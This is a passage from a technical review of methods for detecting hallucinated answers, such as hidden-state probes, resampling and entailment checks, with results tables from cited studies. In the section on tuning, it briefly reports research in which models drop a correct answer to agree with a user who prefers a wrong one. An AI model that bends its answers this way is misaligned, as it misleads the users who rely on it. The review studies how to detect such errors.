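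Earlier probes often read the last token of the reply. Orgad and colleagues found that the signal of correctness was strong at the end of the question, weakened as the reply began, peaked at the answer, then fell and only partly recovered by the end of the reply. The signal is probably weaker there because a hidden state mainly serves to predict the next token. At the end of the reply, the model is predicting a closing word or a stop, which depends little on whether the answer was right.

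The table shows AUROCs on TriviaQA for two instruction-tuned models.

| Detector | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest logit among the answer tokens | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| P(True), better of two versions | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Probe at the last token of the reply | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Probe at the last answer token | 0.85 | 0.83 |

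Moving the probe to the answer raised AUROC by 0.14 for Mistral but by only 0.02 for Llama. On math problems, it raised AUROC by 0.18 for Mistral and 0.13 for Llama. On TriviaQA, the probe beat the best logit score by 0.10 for Mistral and 0.04 for Llama.

If the whole reply is "Hartford", the answer token is also the last word of the reply, so the problem largely disappears. For longer replies, software must first find the answer in the text. Orgad and colleagues used an instruction-tuned model to do this, which adds a step that can fail. Reading the hidden state at the end of the question avoids that step, but that state cannot depend on the answer the model then gives. If the model answers "Hartford" in one sample and "Boston" in another, both answers get the same score.

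### Semantic entropy probes

In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) train a probe to predict semantic entropy instead of correctness, so they don't need reference answers. For each training question, they save a hidden state from the greedy answer and calculate the semantic entropy of ten sampled answers. The probe learns to predict from the hidden state whether the entropy is high or low.

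The cutoff between high and low makes the scores within each group as similar as possible, measured by their total squared distance from the group's average. For scores of 0, 0, 0.3, 1.6 and 2.0, the best cutoff falls between 0.3 and 1.6, which gives a total of 0.14. A cutoff between 0 and 0.3 would give 1.58.

After training, the probe needs one pass through the model instead of ten extra answers. It can also read the hidden state before the answer begins, so a system could decline a question without generating anything. Kossen and colleagues tested the method on models including Llama 2, Mistral 7B and Phi-3 Mini, with brief and sentence-length answers. On new tasks, their probes did better than probes trained to predict correctness but worse than the sampling methods they replace.

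Like semantic entropy itself, the approach also cannot detect wrong answers that the model repeats consistently across samples, because an accurate prediction of their entropy is low. If a model's samples nearly always agree, there are also few high-entropy examples to train on.

### Confident misconceptions

Probes trained on correctness are designed to avoid this limitation, and they seem to have an advantage on TruthfulQA. *The Confidence Manifold* compared them with methods based on the model's output.

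| AUROC on TruthfulQA | P(True) | Semantic entropy | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.94 |

P(True) and semantic entropy do badly here because a model may favor a common misconception as strongly as a fact. A probe is trained on labels that mark the misconceptions as wrong, so it can use any difference in the hidden states that correlates with those labels, including differences that have little effect on what the model writes.

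On ordinary questions, a model's confidence in an answer is already a good guide to whether the answer is hallucinated. For Qwen2-7B on three other datasets, P(True) had AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.95, and the distance rule had AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.97.

The TruthfulQA result may not carry over to a chatbot, because the researchers gave the model a right and a wrong answer to each question and read its hidden states after each one. A deployed detector has to judge an answer the model generated itself. Semantic entropy depends on generated answers, so it and the hidden-state method were not doing quite the same task.

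The probe might also have learned to recognize popular misconceptions rather than false statements in general. The researchers ruled out some simpler cues. A probe that used only answer length had an AUROC of 0.54, and the full probe still reached 0.93 on unseen paraphrases. But the full probe could still be relying on the content of the misconceptions, and the same probes did badly on other datasets.

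### Probes on unfamiliar data

In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) trained or tuned five detectors for Llama 2 7B on RAGTruth, a collection of model responses based on supplied material, and tested them on SQuAD.

| Detector | AUROC on RAGTruth | AUROC on SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic probe | 0.80 | 0.51 |
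| Random forest (a vote among decision trees) | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| SAPLMA (a small neural network) | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| ReDeEP (measures the use of supplied text against memory) | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| Classifier on features from a sparse autoencoder | 0.71 | 0.48 |

More complex detectors had no clear advantage over the logistic probe. A logistic probe trained on RAGTruth's question-answering portion also scored 0.51 on SQuAD, so a change in the type of task does not fully explain the failure.

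Even the scores on RAGTruth were misleading. The collection combines answers to questions, summaries, and descriptions written from structured data. Llama 2 7B hallucinated in 86% of its descriptions, 52% of its answers and 46% of its summaries. A rule that flagged every description and nothing else had an AUROC of 0.71, close to ReDeEP's 0.73 and level with a semantic entropy probe. The description task could be identified perfectly from the hidden states, so a probe could score well by recognizing the format of the prompt.

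CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023), in *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, trained probes on Llama-2-13B to detect hallucinations in summaries, dialogue and restaurant descriptions. The probes worked well on the task they were trained on but poorly on the others. Probes trained on errors that people had edited into the data also worked poorly on errors the model made itself, which is another reason for caution about results from supplied answers.

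Orgad and colleagues found that probes transferred better between tasks that use similar skills, such as TriviaQA and two other sets that test factual recall. Across ten datasets, however, the probes rarely did better than the best logit score, which needs no training. The researchers also scored the probes generously, counting an AUROC of 0.3 as 0.7 on the grounds that the signal was present but reversed. Someone using a probe on new questions would not know to reverse its output.

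Training probes on several datasets helps them generalize to new ones. In *The Confidence Manifold*, probes trained only on TruthfulQA had average AUROCs between 0.39 and 0.66 on three other datasets. The researchers then trained probes on several datasets at once and tested them on one they had left out.

| Average AUROC on other datasets | Trained on TruthfulQA only | Trained on several datasets |
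|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.39 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.66 | 0.91 |

This suggests that a probe trained on a single dataset often learns the wrong direction, even when a more general one exists. These answers were also supplied, so the improvement still needs to be tested on answers the models generate. For a probe trained on long texts, short answers would differ from the training data in length as well as subject.

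### Familiar subjects and true answers

Probes may respond to whether a model is recalling something familiar, which often coincides with a correct answer. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 12,293 factual prompts. Given "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of", a model with no information about her might continue with "Portland". Given the same prompt about Barack Obama, who was born in Honolulu, it might continue with "Chicago" because his name and the city's often appear together.

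To separate these kinds of error, the researchers blocked information about the person from reaching the point where the model chose its answer. If this changed the output probabilities more than it did on average for right answers, they classed the error as associated with the subject, and otherwise as unassociated. They then measured how well several detectors distinguished each kind of error from right answers.

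| AUROC, Llama-3-8B | Unassociated errors ("Portland") | Associated errors ("Chicago") |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probe on the subject's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probe on attention to the subject | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views for the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Page views contain no information about the model or its answer, yet they identified unassociated errors nearly as well as the probes did. A probe could therefore do well on these errors mainly by recognizing obscure subjects. The probes could still weakly detect associated errors, which the two simpler measures could not.

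Part of this result is unsurprising, because the sorting method classes an error as associated only if the model relied on the subject about as heavily as it does for right answers. However, the two kinds of error also differed in ways that were not used to sort them, such as the size of the hidden states for the subject's name.

Associated errors made up only 16% of Llama-3-8B's errors, so a detector could miss most of them and still score well overall. They made up 29% of the errors about the most popular subjects, which users may ask about more often.

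Orgad and colleagues' results on repeated sampling fit this account. They sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question and trained probes to recognize different patterns of answers. AUROCs were 0.84 to 0.90 for identifying questions with many different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions with a consistent wrong answer. Probes therefore seem to work best on the arbitrary errors that resampling already catches, though they use less compute.

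### What probes add to simpler information

A probe might also get a good score by recognizing hard questions. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) tested this by comparing probes with classifiers that used only information about the question, such as its words, length, subject area and expected difficulty. The probes read the hidden state just before the answer began.

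On 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema, the probe for Qwen3-1.7B was only 2.4 percentage points more accurate than the best of these classifiers, a difference within the noise. The probe for Llama 3.2 3B, by contrast, beat the classifiers by 21 to 25 points on samples from PopQA and TriviaQA, and it kept most of its advantage over always guessing the more common label when Kazei moved it between datasets. Model size does not seem to explain the contrast, because Qwen3-4B's margin was within 2 points of Qwen3-1.7B's. One weakness is that Qwen3-1.7B graded the answers from every model, including Llama's.

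Question difficulty cannot fully explain why hidden states help detect wrong answers, because they also help separate right from wrong answers to the same question, where difficulty is constant. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested this in models that run text through the same layers several times. Early in the model's reasoning, hidden states added little beyond difficulty when comparing answers across questions, but they still helped separate right from wrong answers to the same question. Orgad and colleagues found a similar result when they used a probe to choose among 30 sampled answers. Accuracy rose by 30 to 40 points in some groups of questions, including some where the model usually gave a wrong answer but occasionally gave the right one.

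In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) built a detector that used the prompt, the text of the answer, the model's probabilities and several sampled answers. They then measured how much AUROC rose when they added hidden states.

| Gain in AUROC from hidden states | Recalling an identifier | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.002 | 0.029 |
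| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.004 | 0.060 |

The questions were about cybersecurity. In the recall task, the model had to give the catalog number of an attack technique or software weakness from its description. The first column is weak evidence about factual recall in general, because an answer counted as wrong only if it contained a number that was not in the catalog, so a valid number for the wrong weakness counted as right. For Qwen, the number alone gave an AUROC of 0.98, which left almost no room for improvement. The multiple-choice gains are more informative, and they suggest that hidden states modestly but usefully improve a detector that already uses the model's output well.

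### Internal signals before and after tuning

Instruction tuning seems to change a model's internal representation of truth less than it changes the confidence of its answers. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared Llama-3.1-8B with its instruction-tuned version and with a version that had only supervised tuning. They gave each model simple statements, such as "The city of Seattle is in France", and calculated the difference between the average hidden states for true and false statements. This difference is a direction in hidden-state space that can serve as the weights of a probe.

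The directions from the three models were very similar. The researchers then used the base model's probe on the tuned model. In each test, they trained on five sets of statements and tested on the sixth.

| Accuracy on the tuned model | Tuned model's own probe | Base model's probe |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 94.7% | 95.9% |
| Spanish–English translations | 95.2% | 98.9% |
| Inventors | 88.7% | 92.2% |
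| Animal classes | 98.8% | 96.5% |
| Chemical symbols | 96.2% | 95.1% |
| Assorted facts | 82.5% | 80.9% |

The base model's probe was never more than 2.3 points worse and was sometimes better. Yet Huang, Li and colleagues found that tuning made the same model's calibration on trivia questions much worse. The two results are compatible if tuning mostly changes how a model turns its internal states into output probabilities. Du and colleagues looked for the cause in "entropy neurons", which adjust a model's confidence without changing which token it ranks first, but found them much the same before and after tuning.

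This evidence is less direct for hallucinations because the models were judging statements supplied to them. Orgad and colleagues used the models' own answers to probe for different answer patterns, and found moderate differences in both directions between base and tuned models. For consistently wrong answers, AUROC was 0.59 in both base models, 0.67 in tuned Mistral and 0.64 in tuned Llama 3. For consistently right answers, it was lower after tuning, by 0.06 and 0.05 respectively. Tuning also changes which questions fall into each group, so these differences do not isolate its effect on the hidden states.

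Tuning does seem to alter the signal when a model gives a wrong answer to agree with a user. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) asked models science and math questions, then asked again with a message from a supposedly expert user who preferred a particular answer. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements detected cases where the model switched from its original answer to the user's, with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of 70-billion- and 8-billion-parameter Llama models. In the tuned versions, AUROC fell to 0.62 and 0.59.

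A probe trained on all the statement types together, including these agreeable answers, worked well on the tuned 70-billion-parameter model, so the signal was still there. A developer who reuses a base model's probe should therefore retrain it with examples of such answers.

Some kinds of tuning might even strengthen internal signals. Kazei points out that Llama 3's developers trained it to refuse questions it had answered confidently but incorrectly, while the published reports for Qwen3 and Gemma describe no similar step. That could explain why Llama's probe was so much better. Kazei did not test the base version of Llama 3.2 3B, so the difference could also come from pretraining.

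## Moving detectors between long texts and short answers

Probes often fail on unfamiliar data, which can include answers of a different length from those they were trained on. Researchers built several of the best-known detectors for biographies and other long texts. The steps that look up a claim, compare it with new samples or read the hidden state at each token can also work on a short answer if the detector has the question too. The steps that average over many claims do not transfer. Farquhar and colleagues adapted semantic entropy from short answers to biographies by turning each claim into short questions.

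### Detectors that look up each claim

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna et al., 2023) scores biographies by the share of their claims that Wikipedia supports. A language model splits each biography into atomic facts, short sentences with one piece of information each. The biographies in the study contained 26 to 41 atomic facts on average, depending on the model that wrote them. For each fact, the software retrieves five passages from the person's Wikipedia page and prompts another model to label the fact true or false.

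The table follows these steps for a biography of Mary I of England, one of the paper's examples, and for the answer "1912".

| Step | Biography of Mary I | "1912" |
|---|---|---|
| Split the text | "Mary I was Queen of England", "Mary I was the daughter of Henry VIII" and many more | nothing to split |
| Choose a page | Mary I's Wikipedia page | no subject to look up |
| Find passages | the five that best match each fact | any that mention the number |
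| Ask the checker | "Mary I was the daughter of Henry VIII. True or False?" | "1912. True or False?" |
| Average the results | the share of facts supported | 0% or 100% |

In a biography, earlier sentences show who "her" refers to in "her half-brother". Even so, when Min and colleagues examined 30 mistakes by their best checker, about 7% involved facts that depended on missing context. A short answer like "1912" always depends on context it doesn't contain.

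Rewriting the question and answer as one statement, such as "The Titanic sank in 1912", restores most of the missing information. FActScore also requires a page to search. Choosing one is easy when the prompt is "Tell me a bio of Mary I" but harder for general questions. SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator) avoids this problem. It also splits a text into facts, but it checks each one with a Google search (*HalluLens*, 2025).

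The checker should judge the whole statement instead of comparing two short answers. Min and colleagues tried turning each claim into a question and comparing the answer with the one in the claim. For the true claim that Samuel Oboh is an architect, the question was about Oboh's job and the answer was "Vice President", which was also true but didn't match. With the same retrieved passages, this method was consistently worse than asking whether the claim was true.

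Detectors probably lose little when a short answer can't be split into smaller claims. *MiniCheck* (2024) tested splitting on claims that typically contained two to four facts. Splitting made almost no difference to GPT-4's accuracy, had mixed effects on specialized checkers, and multiplied the cost by two to four. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) cites evidence that splitting helps weak checkers more than strong ones. Splitting can reduce accuracy if the evidence does not match each smaller claim, according to *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026).

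Losing the average over many facts matters more, because wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected facts can cancel out in an average. FActScore's automatic estimates came within 2 percentage points of human scores, but both were averages of this kind. The table compares two of the checkers on ChatGPT's biographies, in which human annotators found 58.3% of facts supported. F1 combines the share of unsupported facts that a checker catches with the share of its warnings that are correct.

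| Checker | Estimated share supported | F1 on individual facts |
|---|---|---|
| Small LLaMA model with an added word-likelihood test | 58.7% | 70.5 |
| ChatGPT | 65.1% | 80.2 |

The LLaMA checker was more accurate on average, but ChatGPT was better at judging individual facts. A short answer contains only one claim, so a developer should choose a checker by its accuracy on individual claims.

Looking up evidence should help as much with short answers as with biographies. On InstructGPT's biographies, a small LLaMA checker had an F1 of 61 with no evidence, 66 with other samples from InstructGPT and 79 with retrieved passages. However, none of these studies tested FActScore or SAFE on one-phrase answers, so the argument for using them there is based on how they work and on tests with longer claims.

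### How SelfCheckGPT works

SelfCheckGPT detects hallucinations without an outside source. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) had GPT-3 write 238 biographies, then sampled 20 more versions of each at temperature 1. The detector compares every sentence of the original with each new version, because true details should recur more consistently than invented ones.

The researchers tried five ways to make the comparison. In the most accurate one, another model decides whether a new version supports the sentence. Support scores 0 and lack of support scores 1, so a sentence that 5 of the 20 versions fail to support scores 0.25. A cheaper variant uses an entailment model and calculates

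score = P(contradiction) ÷ (P(contradiction) + P(entailment))

averaged over the 20 versions. A biography's overall score is the average over its sentences, of which there were about eight.

The version that asks a model scored 93.4 for area under the precision–recall curve, and the entailment version scored 92.5. Guessing would score 73, because 73% of the sentences contained errors. Using GPT-3's own token probabilities scored at most 87.5.

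If the text to check is just "1912", the samples might be "1912" or "1911". The original method compares them without the question, so the comparison may be meaningless. The entailment formula can hide this problem because it ignores the "neutral" probability. If the entailment model gives neutral 96%, contradiction 3% and entailment 1%, the score is 0.03 ÷ (0.03 + 0.01), or 0.75, even though the high neutral probability indicates almost no relation between the texts.

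A short answer also has only one sentence to score, so the detector can't average errors across sentences. Averaging eight sentence scores would reduce the typical error by about 65% if the errors were independent. The detector can still average over the 20 samples.

With the question attached, SelfCheckGPT essentially measures the fraction of samples that disagree with the answer. This is one advantage over semantic entropy, which assigns the same score to every answer to a question. If six of ten samples are "1998", three are "1999" and one is "2001", and SelfCheckGPT judges every comparison correctly, "1998" gets a score of 0.4 and "2001" gets 0.9.

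### SelfCheckGPT on short answers

In *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, Li, Dai and Li (2026) tested SelfCheckGPT on questions that three instruction-tuned models answered in phrases or sentences. The table compares semantic entropy with the version of SelfCheckGPT that prompts a model.

| AUROC, SelfCheckGPT / semantic entropy | TriviaQA | SQuAD | NQ-Open |
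|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.685 / 0.745 | 0.548 / 0.708 | 0.588 / 0.657 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 0.758 / 0.778 | 0.630 / 0.705 | 0.690 / 0.676 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.707 / 0.732 | 0.711 / 0.692 | 0.725 / 0.715 |

SelfCheckGPT still worked on these short answers, but semantic entropy did better in six of the nine tests, and its average AUROC was about 0.04 higher. A version of SelfCheckGPT that counts matching words had an AUROC of only 0.536 on TriviaQA with LLaMA3-8B.

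LLaMA3-8B gave the same answer in all ten samples for about 12% of its errors on SQuAD. Li and colleagues tried to make such errors detectable by fine-tuning the model to vary its answers. Training on several paraphrases of each right answer raised semantic entropy's AUROC on TriviaQA from 0.778 to 0.807, but accuracy fell from 69% to 61%. A version trained with DPO to favor varied lists of answers over repetitive ones reached 0.816 without reducing accuracy.

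In *Does the Ranking Hold?*, Mittal and Mittal (2026) tested the entailment version on TriviaQA with two 3-billion-parameter models compressed to run on small devices. They compared it with a simple measure of word overlap between the answer and five samples.

| AUROC on TriviaQA | Word overlap | SelfCheckGPT | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.836 | 0.723 | 0.691 |
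| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 0.873 | 0.856 | 0.892 |

Word overlap may be enough for short answers, but we can't tell from this experiment whether it is better. Only 12 of Llama's 200 answers and 5 of Qwen's were graded as right, so moving just one of Qwen's right answers in the ranking could change the AUROC by up to 0.2. The three methods' confidence intervals overlapped for both models. The accuracy is also suspiciously low compared with the 59% to 69% that Li and colleagues measured for somewhat larger models on TriviaQA, so the grading may have rejected many right answers.

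Resampling detectors can also have problems when the subject changes. In Muhammed, Tuccari and colleagues' *SelfCheck-Eval* (2026), methods that worked well on biographies could detect wrong solutions to competition math problems but often failed to recognize correct ones.

### Labeling entities by web search

The most direct test of transfer between long and short answers comes from *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025), which trained probes to flag errors as a model writes. The training labels came from web searches, but the finished probe uses only the model's hidden states, so it doesn't have to wait for a search on every claim.

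The researchers prompted instruction-tuned models to write long, detailed responses about people, medicine, law and other subjects. Claude 4 Sonnet then picked out the entities, such as names, dates and citations, and searched the web to check whether each was right in its context. It labeled each entity "supported", "not supported" or "insufficient information". The researchers counted entities with either of the last two labels as hallucinations, so a true but obscure detail could count as an error.

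In one of several checks on the labels, a person independently labeled 50 entities and agreed with Claude on 84% of them. In another, the researchers inserted 904 errors into rewritten Wikipedia passages. Claude caught 729, or 80.6%, and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities it checked. It missed the other 175 errors because it never picked them out for checking.

When most entities are right, false alarms can make up a large share of the hallucination labels. If 200 of 1,000 entities were wrong, these rates would give about 161 correct flags and 126 false ones, so only 56% of the flagged entities would be wrong. Labels this noisy limit both what a probe can learn and how accurately researchers can measure its performance on long text.

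### A probe that scores every token

The simpler of the two probes is a logistic classifier that reads one layer near the end of the model and gives each token a probability of belonging to a hallucinated entity. An entity's score is the highest probability among its tokens. The other probe also trains LoRA weights inside the model, which improves detection but can change what the model writes. Adding a penalty for such changes kept Llama-3.1-8B's general performance close to that of the original model, with little loss in detection.

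Taking the highest score is useful because an error may affect only part of an entity. In "born in 2002", perhaps only the last two digits are wrong. The training loss therefore combines two terms:

loss = (1 − ω) × token loss + ω × span-max loss

The token loss compares each token's score with its label, while the span-max loss compares only the highest score in each entity with the entity's label. During training, ω rises from 0 to 1, so the feedback covers every token at first and gradually shifts to the most informative token in each entity.

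Suppose three tokens in a hallucinated entity have scores of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9. Before any weighting, their token losses add up to

−ln 0.1 − ln 0.1 − ln 0.9 = 4.71

but the span-max loss is only −ln 0.9, or 0.11, because one high score is enough. If the entity were right, the same scores would give a span-max loss of −ln(1 − 0.9), or 2.30, because every token should then score low.

This design suits short answers because it doesn't need a second claim or sentence. If the answer is a single token, the highest score is that token's score. The hidden state also reflects the question, since the model has already processed it.

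### Results on long and short answers

The table compares the probes with three measures of uncertainty. Perplexity measures how improbable the generated tokens were under the model. LongFact contains prompts for detailed factual responses.

| AUROC | Llama-3.1-8B, LongFact | Llama-3.1-8B, TriviaQA | Llama-3.3-70B, LongFact | Llama-3.3-70B, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
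| Token entropy | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Linear probe | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| LoRA probe | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

The probes had a clear advantage on long text. They did about as well on HealthBench, a set of medical prompts not used in their training, with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.91. On TriviaQA, token entropy beat the linear probe for the 8-billion-parameter model, so a developer who can't train LoRA weights might gain nothing from a probe there.

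The TriviaQA scores do not show that the probes transfer from long text, because their training data included other TriviaQA questions. The test was also easier than ordinary trivia, because Obeso and colleagues sampled five answers to each question and kept only questions that the model got all right or all wrong. A question that the model answers correctly 60% of the time had about a 9% chance of being included, so this filter removed many of the questions on which a single answer is hardest to judge.

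All three uncertainty measures did better on TriviaQA than on LongFact, by 0.14 to 0.20 for the smaller model and 0.10 to 0.13 for the larger one. The selection of questions probably explains part of this gap. Another likely reason is that a trivia question usually has one right answer, while a sentence such as "She later worked with…" can have many correct endings, so a model may be uncertain about what to write next without being wrong.

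Asking the models directly whether a sentence contained a hallucination also worked better on short answers, with AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.89 on TriviaQA compared with 0.58 to 0.68 on long text. Training the models for this task helped only slightly.

### Training on one length and testing on the other

To test transfer itself, Obeso and colleagues trained separate linear probes for Llama-3.1-8B on long responses only and on TriviaQA answers only.

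| Test data | Result |
|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Probes trained on long text came within 0.05 AUROC of those trained on short answers |
| LongFact | Probes trained on short answers stayed about 0.10 behind those trained on long text |

The second gap persisted no matter how many training examples the researchers used. Long responses contain many kinds of entities in many positions, so a probe trained on them probably has to learn a more general signal. This explanation fits the earlier finding that training on several datasets helps probes work on new ones.

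Two differences in the data may exaggerate the asymmetry. A long response provides labels for many entities, while a TriviaQA answer provides only one, so probes trained on long text received more labels from the same number of examples. The labels also came from different sources. A probe trained on long text could learn Claude's labeling habits, such as flagging obscure details, and score higher on LongFact as a result, while a probe trained on TriviaQA could not learn them.

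The transfer to short answers is encouraging, but the evidence comes from one 8-billion-parameter model and one trivia set with the mixed questions removed. The researchers expect LoRA probes to show the same pattern but did not test this.

They also found that a probe could classify text from a different model if the probe's own model processed that text. AUROCs were typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on text from the probe's own model. A developer could use an open model to check responses from a closed one, but would have to run both. That test used long responses, so the method still needs testing on short answers.

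### Selective answering on SimpleQA

Obeso and colleagues also used LoRA probes to stop models from giving risky answers to SimpleQA's short factual questions. If any token scored above a cutoff, the software stopped the reply and returned "I don't know". The table shows their results at a cutoff of 0.5, converted to answers per 1,000 questions.

| Model | Right answers, before → after | Wrong answers, before → after | Accuracy when answering |
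|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20 → 11 | 81 → 11 | 20% → 49% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 212 → 96 | 549 → 95 | 28% → 50% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 55 → 29 | 240 → 47 | 19% → 38% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 54 → 21 | 544 → 71 | 9% → 23% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 44 → 13 | 750 → 99 | 6% → 11% |

The probes removed 80% to 87% of wrong answers but also 46% to 71% of right ones. Llama-3.3-70B lost more than half of its right answers, and about half of the answers it still gave were wrong. Obeso and colleagues consider this trade-off impractical.

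These results are much weaker than the TriviaQA scores suggest. For Llama-3.3-70B, the cutoff caught 83% of wrong answers and 55% of right ones, which gives an AUROC of

(1 + 0.83 − 0.55) / 2 = 0.64

if ties count as half. The same calculation gives 0.58 to 0.70 for the other models. The full scores would probably rank answers somewhat better than one cutoff does, but the gap from 0.98 on TriviaQA is large. SimpleQA included questions that a model might get right only some of the time, and any token in the reply could trigger a refusal, not just the answer. A high score on selected trivia questions is therefore a poor guide to how many good answers a working system would lose.

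### Short answers the study did not cover

TriviaQA and SimpleQA answers are mostly names, dates and other entities, which the probes were trained to check. A probe would also score "Yes" or "No", which are not entities, but Obeso and colleagues did not test whether those scores indicate hallucination.

The researchers also did not specifically test wrong relations between real entities. Trivia covers one form of this error, since a wrong answer such as "Sydney" often names a real place that doesn't fit the question. But if someone asks how Mary I was related to Edward VI and the model replies "his aunt" instead of "his half-sister", the answer contains no name or date to check. In long responses, Claude sometimes labeled a whole phrase to mark such an error, but they did not report separate results for these errors.

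Finally, the probes' labels depend on what is true in the world, not on what a supplied document says. If a shop accepts returns for 14 days and its chatbot answers "30 days", a general web search may not reveal the error, because many other shops allow 30 days. Detecting it requires checking the answer against the shop's policy.

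## Experiments that check an answer against a text

A checker that has the shop's returns policy can compare "30 days" with the policy. It needs no probabilities, extra samples or hidden states, so it can catch an error that the model repeats with full confidence. Its accuracy depends on the quality of the text and on how well it identifies the claim in a short answer.

### Supported answers and true answers

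The checker can get the text in two ways. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a collection of documents and puts the passages it finds in the prompt, and the model is supposed to answer from them. The checker then checks the answer against the same passages. Alternatively, the model answers from memory, and the checker searches for evidence afterwards.

When the prompt includes a passage, experiments usually check whether the passage supports the answer, but a supported answer can still be false. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B a made-up statement that Oliver Trump had won the 2024 election, then asked who the president of the United States was. The model answered with the invented name, which was false but supported by the text.

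A claim can also be true but unsupported by the supplied text. In *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) give the example of a response claiming that a restaurant takes credit cards, when the supplied data contains nothing about payment. Their annotators marked the claim as a hallucination, although it may well be true. RAG applications usually instruct models not to add facts, partly because a model's memory may be out of date. The annotators also gave such claims a separate label, so developers who allow added facts can exclude them.

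In RAG, the model is supposed to answer from a passage, so it is reasonable to treat an answer the passage doesn't support as a hallucination. When the checker searches for evidence after the model has answered, a lack of support may only mean that it found the wrong page. Treating every unsupported answer as a hallucination can then cause many false alarms about obscure facts.

### The steps of an entailment check

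An entailment model compares two texts, so a check of a short answer takes four steps.

1. Rewrite the question and answer as one full statement.
2. Pair the statement with the passage, or with each part of a long passage.
3. Have the entailment model estimate the probabilities that the passage implies the statement, contradicts it or leaves it open.
4. Turn these probabilities into a score and compare it with a cutoff.

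Suppose the shop's policy is "We accept returns for 14 days after delivery", and the chatbot answers "30 days" when a customer asks how long they have. The statement is "Customers can return items for 30 days after delivery". If the entailment model gives probabilities of 0.02 for implied, 0.95 for contradicted and 0.03 for left open, a simple suspicion score is

1 − P(implied) = 0.98

This score also flags statements that the passage neither supports nor contradicts, which suits RAG. For evidence from a later search, the probability of contradiction may be a better score because it doesn't penalize the answer when the search fails.

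Many entailment models accept only a limited amount of text, so software can split a long passage into parts and keep the highest support score from any part. An average can be low even when one part strongly supports the statement. If one of five parts supports it with a probability of 0.95 and the others score 0.05, the average is only 0.23. Even the highest score can be too low if the statement combines facts from two parts.

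The first step, rewriting the answer as a full statement, matters most for short answers, because no passage can imply or contradict a bare "Paris" or "Yes". For "Yes" or "No", the statement must also be correctly affirmative or negative, since a missing "not" reverses the verdict. If the question is "Did Henry VIII die before 1550?", "Yes" becomes "Henry VIII died before 1550" and "No" becomes "Henry VIII did not die before 1550".

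*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of hallucination detectors, used a simple form of rewriting. When a model answered a multiple-choice question with a letter, the software replaced the letter with the text of that option before running the entailment model. The entailment model compared the answer with other samples, as in SelfCheckGPT, but a bare "B" would be just as uninformative when compared with a passage.

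Some checkers take the question, passage and answer as separate inputs, without first rewriting the question and answer as a single statement. They still have to combine the question and answer correctly, and an engineer has no rewritten statement to inspect when the verdict is wrong.

### A two-turn example

A follow-up question makes rewriting harder, because part of its meaning comes from the previous turn. Suppose the passage is:

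"Henry VIII died in 1547, aged 55, and his nine-year-old son became King Edward VI. Edward died in 1553, aged 15."

A user asks who succeeded Henry VIII, and the model correctly answers "Edward VI". The user then asks, "How old was he then?" The table shows how the rewriting affects the verdicts on the right answer, "Nine", and a wrong one, "Fifteen".

| Statement to check | "Nine" (right) | "Fifteen" (wrong) |
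|---|---|---|
| The bare answer | left open | left open |
| Edward VI was … when he became king | implied | contradicted |
| Edward VI was … when he died | contradicted | implied |
| Henry VIII was … when he died | contradicted | contradicted |

Only the second row uses the right person and the right time. The third row has the wrong time for "then", so the check flags the right answer and accepts the wrong one. The last row has the wrong person for "he", so the check rejects both answers.

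Leaving the pronoun in place is also risky. "He was nine then" and "He was 15 then" each match someone in the passage at some time, so an entailment model might accept both. The rewriting software therefore needs the earlier turns as well as the latest question. It must also preserve the language model's mistakes, because if it corrects an answer, the check will pass a statement that the language model never made.

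### RAGTruth

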